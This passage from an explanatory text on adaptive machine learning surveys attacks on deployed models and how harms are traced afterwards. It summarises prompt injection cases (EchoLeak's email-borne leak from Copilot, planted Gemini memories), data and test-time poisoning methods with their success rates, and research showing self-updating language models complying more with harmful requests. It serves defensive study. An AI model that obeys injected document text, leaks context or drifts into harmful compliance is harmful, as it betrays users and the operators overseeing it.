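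An attacker can also alter the objects a sensor records without tampering with the sensor. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The stickers caused a research classifier to label it as a different sign of the researchers' choice in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The attack did not change the model's weights, and removing the stickers would end it.

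The usual defence is to compare one sensor with another, but requiring them to agree makes the system miss more real obstacles. Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss 1% of obstacles, independently. If the car brakes only when both detect something, an attacker has to fool both to cause a false stop, but the car misses about 2% of real obstacles. If it brakes when either detects something, it misses only 0.01%, but an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor, and it also brakes for either sensor's false alarms.

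### Planted documents and memories

A language model reads instructions and facts in the same context, so an outsider's document can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a customer might send a bank a dispute letter that contains instructions for the bank's AI refund assistant. A human reviewer would ignore them, but the assistant may follow them.

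In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The researchers found that an outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve while answering an ordinary question. Text in the email could then make Copilot leak confidential material from its context, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

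A planted memory can outlast the document that caused it. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Google's Gemini could save false long-term memories when asked to summarise a document. Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. Google considered the risk low, partly because a victim would first have to be tricked into using such a document. Gemini also notifies users when it saves a memory. The false memories belonged to one account, so they could not mislead Gemini's other users. A false entry in a shared memory, such as the notes that the bank's assistant keeps for all its reviewers, could mislead everyone who uses it.

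Screening documents for suspicious text catches some attacks, but attackers can reword the text to avoid detection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead restricts what the text can do. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. With these protections, the system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

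This protects against hidden instructions but much less against false information. If a planted refund guide gives the wrong approval limit, the assistant may follow its plan correctly and still recommend the wrong refund, so the bank also has to control who can add documents to the collection.

### Slow poisoning of an online learner

Supplying data to make a model learn something its operator does not want is called data poisoning. The data can be entirely genuine. Suppose customers make 1,000 purchases of a certain kind each month, of which 400 are fraudulent. The bank's model scores them at 0.40, and a reviewer sees every payment that scores 0.25 or more. A gang then makes extra purchases of the same kind with its own money, and the bank correctly labels them honest. After retraining, the score is

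**score = 400 / (1,000 + extra purchases)**

With 300 extra purchases the score is 0.31, and the reviewer still sees all 400 frauds. With 600 it is exactly 0.25. One more purchase takes it below the threshold, and the reviewer sees none of the frauds. The score falls gradually, but the number of frauds caught drops from 400 to zero in one step, so a bank that monitors only that number gets no warning before the drop.

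*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) proves a more general result about attackers who alter the labels of data as it arrives. In simple linear models, accuracy drops abruptly once the strength of the attack passes a critical value. Experiments with larger networks and real data showed similar behaviour. Attacks were especially efficient when the model learned from small batches, because the attacker could adjust to each update.

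Poisoning in the opposite direction may last longer. If someone repeatedly buys from a rival's shop and falsely reports the payments as fraud, the bank's model may learn to block that shop. Blocked payments get no labels, so retraining won't correct the mistake.

One defence is to limit how much any one source can change the model. If the bank counts at most one purchase per card each month, the gang needs 601 cards. But the model then also learns nothing from honest customers' repeat purchases in the same month. A lower learning rate has a similar drawback, because it slows the model's learning about real new frauds as much as it slows the gang.

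### How one user's image affects another's

Test-time adaptation needs no labels, so an attacker doesn't have to get past a reviewer or wait for a dispute. If the model also recalculates its normalisation statistics for each batch, one user's image affects how it processes other users' images in the same batch.

Payment amounts can again stand in for the numbers inside the network. Suppose a batch contains nine honest payments with an average of 50 euros and a standard deviation of 20. One of them is for 90 euros, which the layer again turns into 2, an unusually large value. If an attacker adds a payment of 550 euros, the average rises to 100 and the standard deviation to about 151. The layer then turns the honest 90-euro payment into −0.07, slightly below average, even though the attacker didn't alter that payment.

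This effect ends with the batch. If the model also updates its weights, as Tent does by minimising entropy, the attacker's inputs can affect later batches.

### The attacks of 2023

Wu, Jia and colleagues described what they believed was the first attack of this kind in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). They tested it on standard collections of pictures with added noise, blur or bad weather, including ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10-C, which has ten. The classifiers processed the pictures in batches of 200.

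On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled 10 images in a batch, or 5%, could make the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen image from another user in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. On CIFAR-10-C, controlling 5% of the batch worked in only about a quarter of trials, and the attacker needed 20% to succeed in 83% to 93%. Wu and colleagues also tried to raise the error rate on all the non-malicious images in a batch at once. When 10% of each ImageNet-C batch was malicious, that rate rose from 48% to 79% for a model that only recalculated its normalisation statistics.

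In one study, the attacker knew the model's current weights and could see the other users' images, as a malicious insider might. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumed an attacker who knew which adaptation method the target used but had no access to its weights. This attacker prepared most of the poisoned images on a separate model trained on similar pictures.

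The result that people usually quote from this study is a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after only 10 poisoned images. That model adapted to one image at a time, and no honest images arrived between the poisoned ones, so for that short period the attacker supplied all of the data. In a mixed stream the damage was smaller. When each arriving input had a 20% chance of being poisoned, a model using Tent lost between 2.9 and 11.6 percentage points, depending on the type of picture. Accuracy also declined gradually as the poisoned share grew, without the sudden drop that theory predicts for simpler learners. (These attacks tried to disrupt the model in general, whereas the theory concerns an attacker steering it towards a particular wrong rule.)

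The damage was often reversible. One model received 500 poisoned images followed by 500 unpoisoned ones, and finished with an accuracy of 66.17% on blurred pictures, close to its normal level. When the poisoned images came last, it finished at 44.43%. Unpoisoned data can repair this kind of model, but its users get worse answers until then.

### Whether the attackers were realistic

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that these studies may have exaggerated the danger. An online service keeps its current weights on its own servers, and customers can't normally see each other's images. An attacker also shares the service with honest users and may be detected after sending too many queries. They therefore tested attacks by someone who knows the original model, perhaps because it is public, but not the adapted weights or anyone else's images.

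Under these conditions, a version of the attack by Wu and colleagues raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to only 26.0%. But Su and colleagues designed stronger attacks that met the same conditions. The table shows error rates on honest users' images when the poisoned batches were spread evenly through the stream.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|
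| None (frozen model) | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which skips inputs the model is unsure about | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA, which averages its updates over time | 16.5% | 18.3% |

A frozen model makes many mistakes on these pictures, but an attacker can't add to them by poisoning. Under attack, Tent did far worse than the frozen model, while CoTTA still made fewer than half as many mistakes as the frozen model. The study therefore supports the claim that simple methods are vulnerable even to a limited attacker, while some of the more careful ones lose little average accuracy. It doesn't support the broader claim that the risk was overstated.

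### Screening and slow updates

Su and colleagues also added defences one at a time to a simple entropy-minimising model. Skipping uncertain inputs cut the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% when the attack used images designed to confuse the model, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% when the images were designed to make the model confidently wrong.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness. The model's predictions for malicious images tended to have low entropy, which a filter treats as high confidence. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filter were still malicious. Screening by confidence also discards honest users' unfamiliar images, which may be the ones the model could learn most from.

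The remaining defences in Su and colleagues' experiment made a larger difference. Training the model to give consistent answers for altered copies of each image, a technique called data augmentation, brought the error rates under the two attacks down to 20.1% and 24.0%. Slow averaging reduced them slightly further, to 19.8% and 20.2%. It keeps a second set of weights that moves only a thousandth of the way towards the newest weights at each step:

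**average weightsₜ₊₁ = 0.999 × average weightsₜ + 0.001 × new weightsₜ₊₁**

A single poisoned batch can therefore do little to the average, but the average also adapts slowly when conditions change permanently. Even if the new weights adjust at once, the average covers only about 10% of the distance to them after 100 updates and 63% after 1,000.

Augmentation can also help an attacker. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attacker who sees only the model's answers and resubmits images it has misclassified. The model makes altered copies of each image and trains on them with its own wrong answer as the label, and it may eventually stop recognising a whole category. In the paper's simulation, this collapse required both the repeated mistakes and the augmentation, and slower updates reduced the damage. Hoang and colleagues point out that honest users could cause the same problem by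 accident. For example, a factory might keep sending photographs of one part that its classifier always gets wrong.

Developers can also make a model more resistant by training it on manipulated images before release. This worked against Cong and colleagues' poisoning attack, but it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. Three defences that needed less computation and altered the incoming images, such as by compressing them, did not stop the attack.

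### Medians instead of averages

The normalisation attack works because one extreme value can move an average as far as the attacker likes. A median, the middle value of a sorted list, is much harder to move. Park and colleagues prove that if an attacker controls fewer than half of the values, the median stays between the smallest and largest genuine values.

One defence replaces the average with the median in the model's normalisation layers. It was tested on a model that only recalculated its normalisation statistics. When the attacker controlled 40 of the 200 images in each CIFAR-10-C batch, the defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 84% to 19%. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images per batch, the rate fell from 98% to 0.4%. Without an attack, the change raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. An operator would barely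 notice the increase on CIFAR-10-C, but three extra mistakes per hundred images on ImageNet-C may outweigh the protection if attacks are rare.

The protection is only partial. In the payment example, the attacker's 550-euro payment leaves the median near 50, but Park and colleagues still calculate the spread by averaging squared distances from the median. The standard deviation therefore rises to about 159, and the 90-euro payment is normalised to 0.25 instead of 2. They also tried a robust measure of spread, which gave strong protection but substantially reduced performance.

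Wu and colleagues proposed a milder remedy, which mixes the batch's statistics with fixed ones from training. Mixing them this way, and using only the training statistics in some later layers, reduced the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 50% for a standard model, with negligible loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker with a larger number of malicious images could still succeed.

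### A more selective attack in 2026

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reopened the dispute with an attack that leaves most users' results looking normal. The model gives the attacker's chosen label only to images that contain a particular mark, such as a small patch on a photographed object. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method, the current weights or other users' images.

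The attack succeeded on 88% to 97% of the marked images when tested against five adaptation methods on ImageNet-C. It still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median defence in the reported test. Slow averaging at first held the success rate to about 13%, but altering the attacker's images with blurs, crops and flips raised it to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen had not designed the attack specifically to defeat averaging, so an attack designed to do so may succeed more often.

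The attack still makes the demanding assumption that the attacker's images are in the same batch as the victim's. This would be harder to arrange on a service that randomly assigns images from thousands of users to batches. The mark also has to appear in the victim's image, although the attacker doesn't need access to that image.

These results are compatible with those of Su and colleagues because the studies measure different things. CoTTA's average error hardly rises under a general attack, yet an attacker may control its answers for a few marked images. If one image in a thousand carries the mark, even a perfect attack adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that careful methods can resist attempts to spoil a model for everybody, but it doesn't justify relying on them when one wrong answer could do serious harm, such as letting the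 wrong person through a door. All of these experiments used research benchmarks, so they can't show how often people attack real services or how often they succeed.

### Separate models for separate users

If an attacker's inputs change only the attacker's own copy of the model, those inputs can't harm other users. But keeping copies separate also prevents users from benefiting from each other's data. Federated learning is a compromise in which each device, or client, updates its own copy and sends the weight changes to a server. The server averages these changes into a shared model without collecting the users' data.

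In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on clients that adapt without labels and share the results. Five of the ten clients were malicious and poisoned half the images in each of their batches, so a quarter of all images were poisoned. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 categories, the honest clients' accuracy with Tent and ordinary averaging fell from 68.1% to 55.2%. A frozen model scored 53.2%, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of adapting. With CoTTA, the most robust method in the table above, accuracy fell to 50.7%, below that of the frozen model.

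Half the clients is a very large share for an attacker to control, and reaching that share would be harder on a service with millions of users. But an attacker who can easily create accounts may control many clients at once.

Iftee and colleagues also ran the clients without any sharing. Honest clients using Tent then kept an accuracy of 67.2% during the attack. Without an attack, unshared models scored 68.6% and shared ones 68.1%, so separation did not reduce accuracy in this test. However, honest clients using unshared CoTTA dropped from 66.2% to 61.7% during the attack, even though nothing should have reached them from the malicious clients. Some of the differences in these experiments may therefore have causes other than poisoning.

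Separation has little downside only if each client also has enough data. These clients adapted to batches of 100 images. Someone who photographs three skin marks a year couldn't supply a useful batch, and a bank customer who has never been defrauded has no examples of fraud for training a personal model.

### Certified bounds

Later attacks have overcome, or might overcome, most of these defences. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a stated size can change a particular prediction. The bound on the median is a limited example because it restricts one number inside the network but does not guarantee the final prediction.

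*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a method that can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned training records won't change a prediction. The training data is split into separate parts, one model is trained on each part, and the models vote. Suppose a bank uses 100 models, and 70 vote that a payment is honest while 30 vote that it is fraudulent. Each poisoned record that a gang adds goes to only one model, so 19 records can change at most 19 votes. Even if all 19 switched to fraudulent, the payment would still pass as honest by 51 votes to 49.

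Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version of the ten-category pictures, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test predictions would stay the same if an attacker inserted nine images. The combined models were about 70% accurate, at a time when ordinary networks exceeded 90%. A bank would give up a lot of accuracy for protection against nine records, but the gang in the earlier example could afford 601 purchases.

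## Tracing a harm to the model, the update or the input

Attribution means establishing which cause or party a harm is due to. Suppose a bank refuses a hotel guest's card because its fraud scorer gave a legitimate payment a score of 78, above the blocking threshold of 75. The bank retrained the scorer on Friday, and one of its data feeds has been faulty since Monday. If the scorer's weights had been frozen at release, the bank could at least rule out a change in them. When a model keeps learning after release, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a harm may come from the original training, from what the model learned in use, or from the interaction between them.

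### The counterfactual test

There are at least five possible causes for the bank to check. The original training data may have included too few hotel payments. Friday's update may have changed the weights for the worse. The live input may have been wrong, or correct but unusual. The surrounding software may have applied the wrong threshold. Or a person may have made the decisive choice, for example by switching off manual review for the weekend.

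The usual way to check a possible cause is a counterfactual test, which means working out whether the harm would still have occurred if only that cause had been different. Tesla used this kind of reasoning when it concluded that a later software update might have affected three of the nine low-visibility crashes it analysed.

Suppose the hotel payment would have scored 40 with the old weights and a working feed. The faulty feed adds 20 points and the update adds 18, so the payment scores 78 and is refused. Without the fault it would have scored 58, and without the update it would have scored 60. The payment would have gone through with either of those scores, so both the fault and the update caused the refusal.

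The test fails when either cause would have been enough on its own. If the fault and the update each added 40 points, repairing the feed would leave a score of 80, and so would restoring the old weights. Neither change alone would prevent the refusal, so the test wrongly implies that neither the fault nor the update was a cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a broader condition from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The payment, the threshold and the update are together enough to produce the refusal, but the payment and the threshold are not enough without the update. The update is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the fault.

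Timing alone is weak evidence that an update caused a harm. Banks tend to retrain when fraud is rising, so losses may keep rising after an update even if it made them smaller than they would have been. Porter and colleagues note that two events can appear to be cause and effect when a third has caused both, and that investigators may then need to ask whether changing the supposed cause would change the effect. A bank could test this by running the old model on the same week's payments as the new one.

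### Dividing a rise in errors between two causes

The same test works for error rates. Suppose the bank's scorer has gone from making errors on 2% of payments in spring to 9% now, and both its weights and its inputs have changed since then.

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 5% |
| New model | 3% | 9% |

In ordinary operation the bank sees only the 2% and the 9%. To find the 5%, it has to run a saved copy of the old model on current payments. To find the 3%, it has to run the new model on stored payments from spring. The new model must not have trained on those payments, or the result will look too good.

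The error rate rose by seven percentage points, from 2% to 9%. If the bank counts the change of inputs first, the rate goes from 2% to 5%, and then to 9% with the new model, so the inputs account for three points and the model for four. If it counts the change of model first, the rate goes from 2% to 3%, and then to 9% with the new inputs, so the model accounts for one point and the inputs for six. Both calculations are correct, so a bank that wanted to blame its data supplier could choose the second.

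The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this choice by averaging over all possible orders:

**inputs = ½ × [(5 − 2) + (9 − 3)] = 4.5 points**

**model = ½ × [(3 − 2) + (9 − 5)] = 2.5 points**

The shares always add up to the whole rise, and a change that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. But the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of candidate causes. Five causes have 32 combinations and 120 possible orders.

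### The part that belongs to both

If the two effects had simply added up, the error rate would have been 2 + 3 + 1 = 6%. The other three points are an interaction, which occurs only when the new model meets the new inputs:

**interaction = 9 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 3 points**

For example, the update may have taught the scorer to rely heavily on the number of payments made with a card in the past hour. This helps when the count is right. The old model hardly used the count, so an error in the count did limited damage.

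Grok's failure in July 2025 probably involved a large interaction of this kind between the retired instructions and the hateful threads Grok was answering. The same instructions would have done little harm in a thread about gardening.

The Shapley value gives half of the three points to each cause. This split is a convention, and it depends on how the bank lists the causes. Suppose Friday's update had two parts, new weights and a new way of filling in missing values, and the interaction occurs only when both parts are combined with the new inputs. If the bank lists the parts separately, the three points are divided three ways and the inputs' share falls from 4.5 points to 4, even though the system is the same.

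Using last December instead of last spring as the baseline would give four different error rates and a different division. A feedback loop is another difficulty, because the bank collected the new inputs while the new model was in use. If the old model had stayed in place, thieves might have made different payments, in which case the 5% would not describe what would have happened.

### Why a cause is not yet a fault

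Most people would blame the supplier if it had changed the feed without warning, in breach of its contract, but they would blame the bank if the supplier had given three months' notice and nobody at the bank had read the email. The four error rates and the shares would be the same in both cases.

Porter and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "responsible": being a cause of an outcome, having a role with tasks and duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. They treat a causal contribution as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability and moral responsibility. In their framework, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it can't have legal or moral duties, so only people and institutions can be at fault.

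To decide who was at fault, the bank has to find out who had agreed to check the feed, who approved the update, and whether either could reasonably have foreseen the problem. A large share of the errors can occur without anyone being at fault, for instance when customers start travelling in August. Courts may also have to decide while the cause is still uncertain, and some laws let them presume a causal link that the injured person can't prove.

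Error rates also describe groups of payments, while the hotel guest wants to know about one. On 10,000 current payments, the new model makes 900 errors and the old model would have made 500. Between 400 and 900 of the new model's errors would therefore not have happened with the old model, depending on how many errors the two models share. To find out whether the guest's payment is among them, the bank has to run it through the old model.

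### What a replay needs

Replay means rerunning a past decision with the recorded model version and inputs. If the replay reproduces the original result, an investigator can change one thing at a time and see whether the result changes.

Replaying the scoring of a card payment is fairly simple, but the bank must have stored the numbers exactly as the scorer received them. If it recalculates the hourly payment count from its database after someone has repaired the feed, it will get the correct count, and the replay will show a harmless payment with a low score. The bank also needs the exact weights and the version of the software that prepared the input and applied the threshold.

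For a language model such as the bank's refund assistant, the investigator also needs the full context as it stood at the time, including passages since edited or deleted. The software makes the model's random word choices using a sequence of numbers that depends on a starting value called the random seed, so the investigator needs the seed and the settings that control the randomness as well.

The bank may not have access to the exact weights if it rents the model from another company. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may release new versions under the same model name without telling customers. A replay a month later would then test a different model without the bank knowing.

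### Why the same request can get a different answer

Even with all these records, a replay can fail to reproduce the original output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls the random choice of words but not numerical differences in the calculations before that choice.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, if a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores it picks. The model then generates every later token from different text.

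A language model can give different answers to the same request even with random word choice switched off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, attributes this mainly to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The common explanation had long been parallel computing, in which thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The lab sent the same request 1,000 times under these conditions and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

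Other users can influence an output more directly. *DiFR* (2025) describes models that send each token to one of several specialised parts, called experts. Each expert has limited capacity, so which one handles a token may depend on the other requests in the batch. Replaying a request exactly might therefore require other users' requests, which the operator may have no right to keep.

Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics chips and in batch size, again without random word choice. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that reason at length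 before answering, outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens on practically every problem. Calculating with more digits greatly reduced the variation, but it takes more memory and time.

### How serious the problem is

Some results are more encouraging about reproducing a model's output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which a model that regenerated its output with the same settings matched more than 98% of the original tokens. In the paper's own experiment, agents that wrote code produced identical output each time, while prose varied about as much as a paraphrase. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's service and found that differences were rare and concentrated at a few positions.

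A few differing tokens can still stop a replay from reproducing the original answer. If each token independently had a 2% chance of differing, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match in full. An investigator who wants to know why the assistant recommended a refund may be able to ignore a paraphrase, but not a change from "refuse" to "approve".

Engineers have made quick progress on exact repetition. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a "tractable engineering problem" and reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the overhead to about 34%. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that the modes SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, offer for this purpose do not always produce exact repetition. They compared the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Three of the four configurations they tested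 matched every time with a version of Llama, but all four produced mismatches with a version of Gemma in every type of test, including changes in batch size and reuse of earlier calculations.

A mismatch in raw scores doesn't always change the chosen word, so these tests are stricter than most investigations need. Qin and colleagues also built their own program, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They proved that batching and stored calculations can't alter its results as long as the model and the rest of the set-up stay fixed. It was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. An operator would have to choose such a program before the harm occurs, because it can't make an answer that an ordinary server has already given repeatable.

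### Investigating without an exact replay

When nobody can repeat a calculation exactly, an auditor can instead check whether the recorded answer is plausible. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the server record the model's raw scores each time the model makes a choice. An auditor can then reproduce the choices from those scores and check that the scores are close enough to the ones the stated model should give. These checks can show that the provider ran the model it said it ran.

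An investigator can also repeat the request many times, with and without the suspect input, and compare how often the harm occurs. Suppose the refund assistant approves a large refund in 90 of 100 runs with the false refund guide in its context, and in 5 of 100 without it. At least 85 of every 90 approvals made with the guide, or about 94%, would then not have happened without it. This is strong evidence of the guide's effect, but it can't prove that this particular customer's refund would have been refused without the guide.

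Neither method covers the human decision. A reviewer read the recommendation and approved the refund, and that reviewer can't repeat the decision without remembering the first one. The bank could show similar cases to other reviewers, half of them without the assistant's advice, and compare how often they approve the refund with and without it. This would estimate how likely reviewers in general are to approve, but this reviewer may have been unusually careful or tired.

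### Frozen and updating copies of the same model

Researchers can measure the effect of updating directly by running two copies of a model side by side. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, did this with four open language models. Both copies of each model received the same queries, but one kept its weights frozen while the other updated a small set of added weights after each query. Updating raised the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests by 13 percentage points on average.

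Because the queries, settings and original weights were the same, the difference must come from the updating or from chance. The increase was between 10 and 16 points on each of the four models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether any change to the weights would have had this effect. When the models answered the same queries but trained on other text, most of the increase disappeared, so the content of the updates mattered. The same queries also had a different effect when they arrived in a different order.

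Updating could affect the final answer directly, by changing the weights, or indirectly, by changing the model's earlier answers, which stayed in the conversation as context. For one model, Feng and colleagues tested each set of weights with each conversation history. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance over 100 test cases.

| | History from the frozen copy | History from the updating copy |
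|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 59% | 60% |
| Updated weights | 66% | 73% |

This is a real example of the two-by-two table described for the bank. The total rise is 14 points, and the interaction is 73 − 66 − 60 + 59 = 6. The Shapley value assigns 10 points to the weights and 4 to the history. With 100 cases, each point is one case, so the interaction could be partly due to chance.

The division also depends on what counts as a failure. The researchers sampled ten more answers per case and counted the cases in which at least one answer complied. In the table's order, the rates were 67%, 80%, 71% and 85%. The Shapley values are now only 4.5 of the 18 points for the weights and 13.5 for the conversation history. An investigator would look first at the weights to explain what usually happens, but at the conversation history to explain what could happen in ten attempts.

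In both calculations the updates caused the whole rise, because the second history would not exist without them. Treating the history as a separate cause makes sense when choosing a repair, such as clearing the conversation as well as restoring the weights. It would make less sense as a defence by the company that chose to update the model.

The experiment is a limited guide to real services because the models were small, another language model judged their answers, and the added weights lasted for only one conversation. In a system that keeps its updates for months, an investigator would need a frozen copy of the model from before the first relevant update and would have to give it the same inputs the live system received.

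### Tracing an answer to training examples

If an update caused the harm, the next step is to find which of its examples were responsible. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes. Testing every example this way would take a million training runs for a scorer that learned from a million payments.

Cheaper methods estimate the effect from gradients. If an update moves the weights in a direction that raises the probability of a certain answer, then it contributed to that answer. Feng and colleagues use this idea to explain their results:

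**change in the answer's log-probability ≈ sum over updates of (weight change in the update · gradient of the log-probability)**

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. The approximation uses the gradient at the original weights, so it works best when the updates have moved the weights only a little. After months of updates, the gradient may be quite different. An operator can recalculate the gradient at intermediate versions of the model, but only if it has kept them. A model that follows Cursor's five-hour cycle goes through about 144 versions in a month.

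Even a model as small as the one-feature fraud scorer described earlier shows why it is hard to divide responsibility for a harm among successive updates. Suppose the scorer has its original settings and a review threshold of 0.25, and two honest payments arrive from new shops. Updating on the first lowers the score for such payments from 0.27 to 0.22, and updating on the second lowers it to 0.18. A thief then makes an identical payment, which nobody reviews because its score is below the threshold.

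Without the first payment, the second would have lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.22, and the fraud would still have passed. The same would have happened if the bank had removed only the second payment. Removing one payment at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered, although the fraud would have gone to a reviewer if both had been absent. This problem occurs in large training sets whenever they contain many similar examples.

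The gradient method gives the two identical payments different shares of the credit. The first payment lowered z, the number that the scorer turns into a score, by 0.27 and the second lowered it by 0.22, so the first gets 55%. The first counts for more only because it arrived when the model's error was larger. If it had not arrived, the second would have had the larger effect.

### Replaying the updates

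An operator that wants exact answers can try to replay the training, but rounding is also an obstacle here. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research in which changing a single bit in a model's starting weights led to a vastly different final model. If the bank retrains without one suspicious payment and gets a different scorer, some of the difference may come from rounding.

Careful record-keeping can remove this obstacle. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a method for checking training that a customer has paid another company to do. The method stores sealed records and uses arithmetic that gives the same result every time. In tests on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, replay reproduced all 2,100 training steps exactly. With a similar method, an operator could rerun an update without one example and know that rounding had not caused any difference in the result.

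The rerun still leaves out part of the effect. Suppose a coding assistant learns from a bad example on Monday and makes different suggestions on Tuesday as a result. Programmers react to those suggestions, and the assistant trains on their reactions on Wednesday. A rerun without Monday's example would still use the data recorded on Wednesday, even though that data would have been different without the example. It therefore measures the example's direct effect but misses its effect through the programmers' reactions.

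These limits matter less when many examples share a source. The bank may never learn which of 601 purchases tipped its scorer into missing the frauds, but it can remove all the purchases made with one gang's cards, retrain, and see whether the scorer catches the frauds again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model learns in use, so that investigators can later analyse how its behaviour changed. For this test, the logs would have to include where each example came from.

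### Estimating the sources of risk from outside

Running these tests takes time, and an outsider may have no access to the weights. CENTRY, a framework from November 2026, is meant to estimate where a system's risk comes from while the system runs, using only its inputs and outputs. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the risk into three parts:

**total risk ≈ risk from datasets + risk from hardware + risk from models and algorithms**

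CENTRY predicts what the system will do next and measures how surprising the actual behaviour is. It estimates a hidden risk level for each of the three components. It learns to connect behaviour with causes from a database of earlier cases in which an experiment or investigation supported a particular explanation. If a component's risk level goes over its limit, CENTRY can intervene, for example by switching off a data source.

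Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. It normally answers cautiously, but in the example it says confidently, without citing a source, that a combination of two medicines needs no special review. CENTRY had estimated a 4% probability of such an answer. It rates the datasets at 0.977, the model at 0.036 and the hardware at 0.011. It therefore restricts the assistant to approved sources and requires two of them to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer.

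These numbers illustrate the calculation, but they aren't evidence that it finds the right cause. Banerjee and Raju chose the estimates behind the ratings rather than deriving them from data. In the example, CENTRY can't detect that the assistant was using a poor source. It treats the datasets as suspect because they explained similar behaviour in earlier cases. A bad model update that made the assistant equally overconfident could get the same ratings.

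The framework does include a proof that it can identify the source under certain conditions. Only one component may have changed, the noise must follow a bell curve, and each component must affect the system's behaviour in a way that doesn't overlap with the others. If s is the size of the change's effect relative to the noise, then

**probability of naming the wrong source ≤ 7 × e^(−s²/8)**

The formula guarantees an error of at most 5% only when s is at least about 6.3. Below about 3.9, it gives a number above 1 and guarantees nothing, although CENTRY might still do well in practice. Repeated observations help, and when s is 1, a related result requires about 40 independent observations to tell two candidate sources apart with 95% confidence. Interactions with a deployed system are often not independent, so the real number could be much higher.

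Another result covers several components changing at once, but it assumes that their effects simply add together. The bank's three-point interaction violates this assumption. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their formula for total risk is "not a claim" that the components are causally independent, and that the operator's calibration of the ratings determines how any interaction is divided among the three parts. They also omit human oversight and the setting of use, or include them only indirectly, and they have not yet tested CENTRY on real systems.

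The CENTRY paper proposes a suitable test, which is to deliberately degrade the data, restrict the hardware or substitute a weaker model, and check whether only the corresponding rating rises. If CENTRY passed, an operator could use its ratings to decide which component to investigate first. For the hotel guest's payment, the bank would still have to rerun the transaction with the old weights and with the repaired feed to find out whether either would have led to approval.

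## Who is liable when a learning product causes damage

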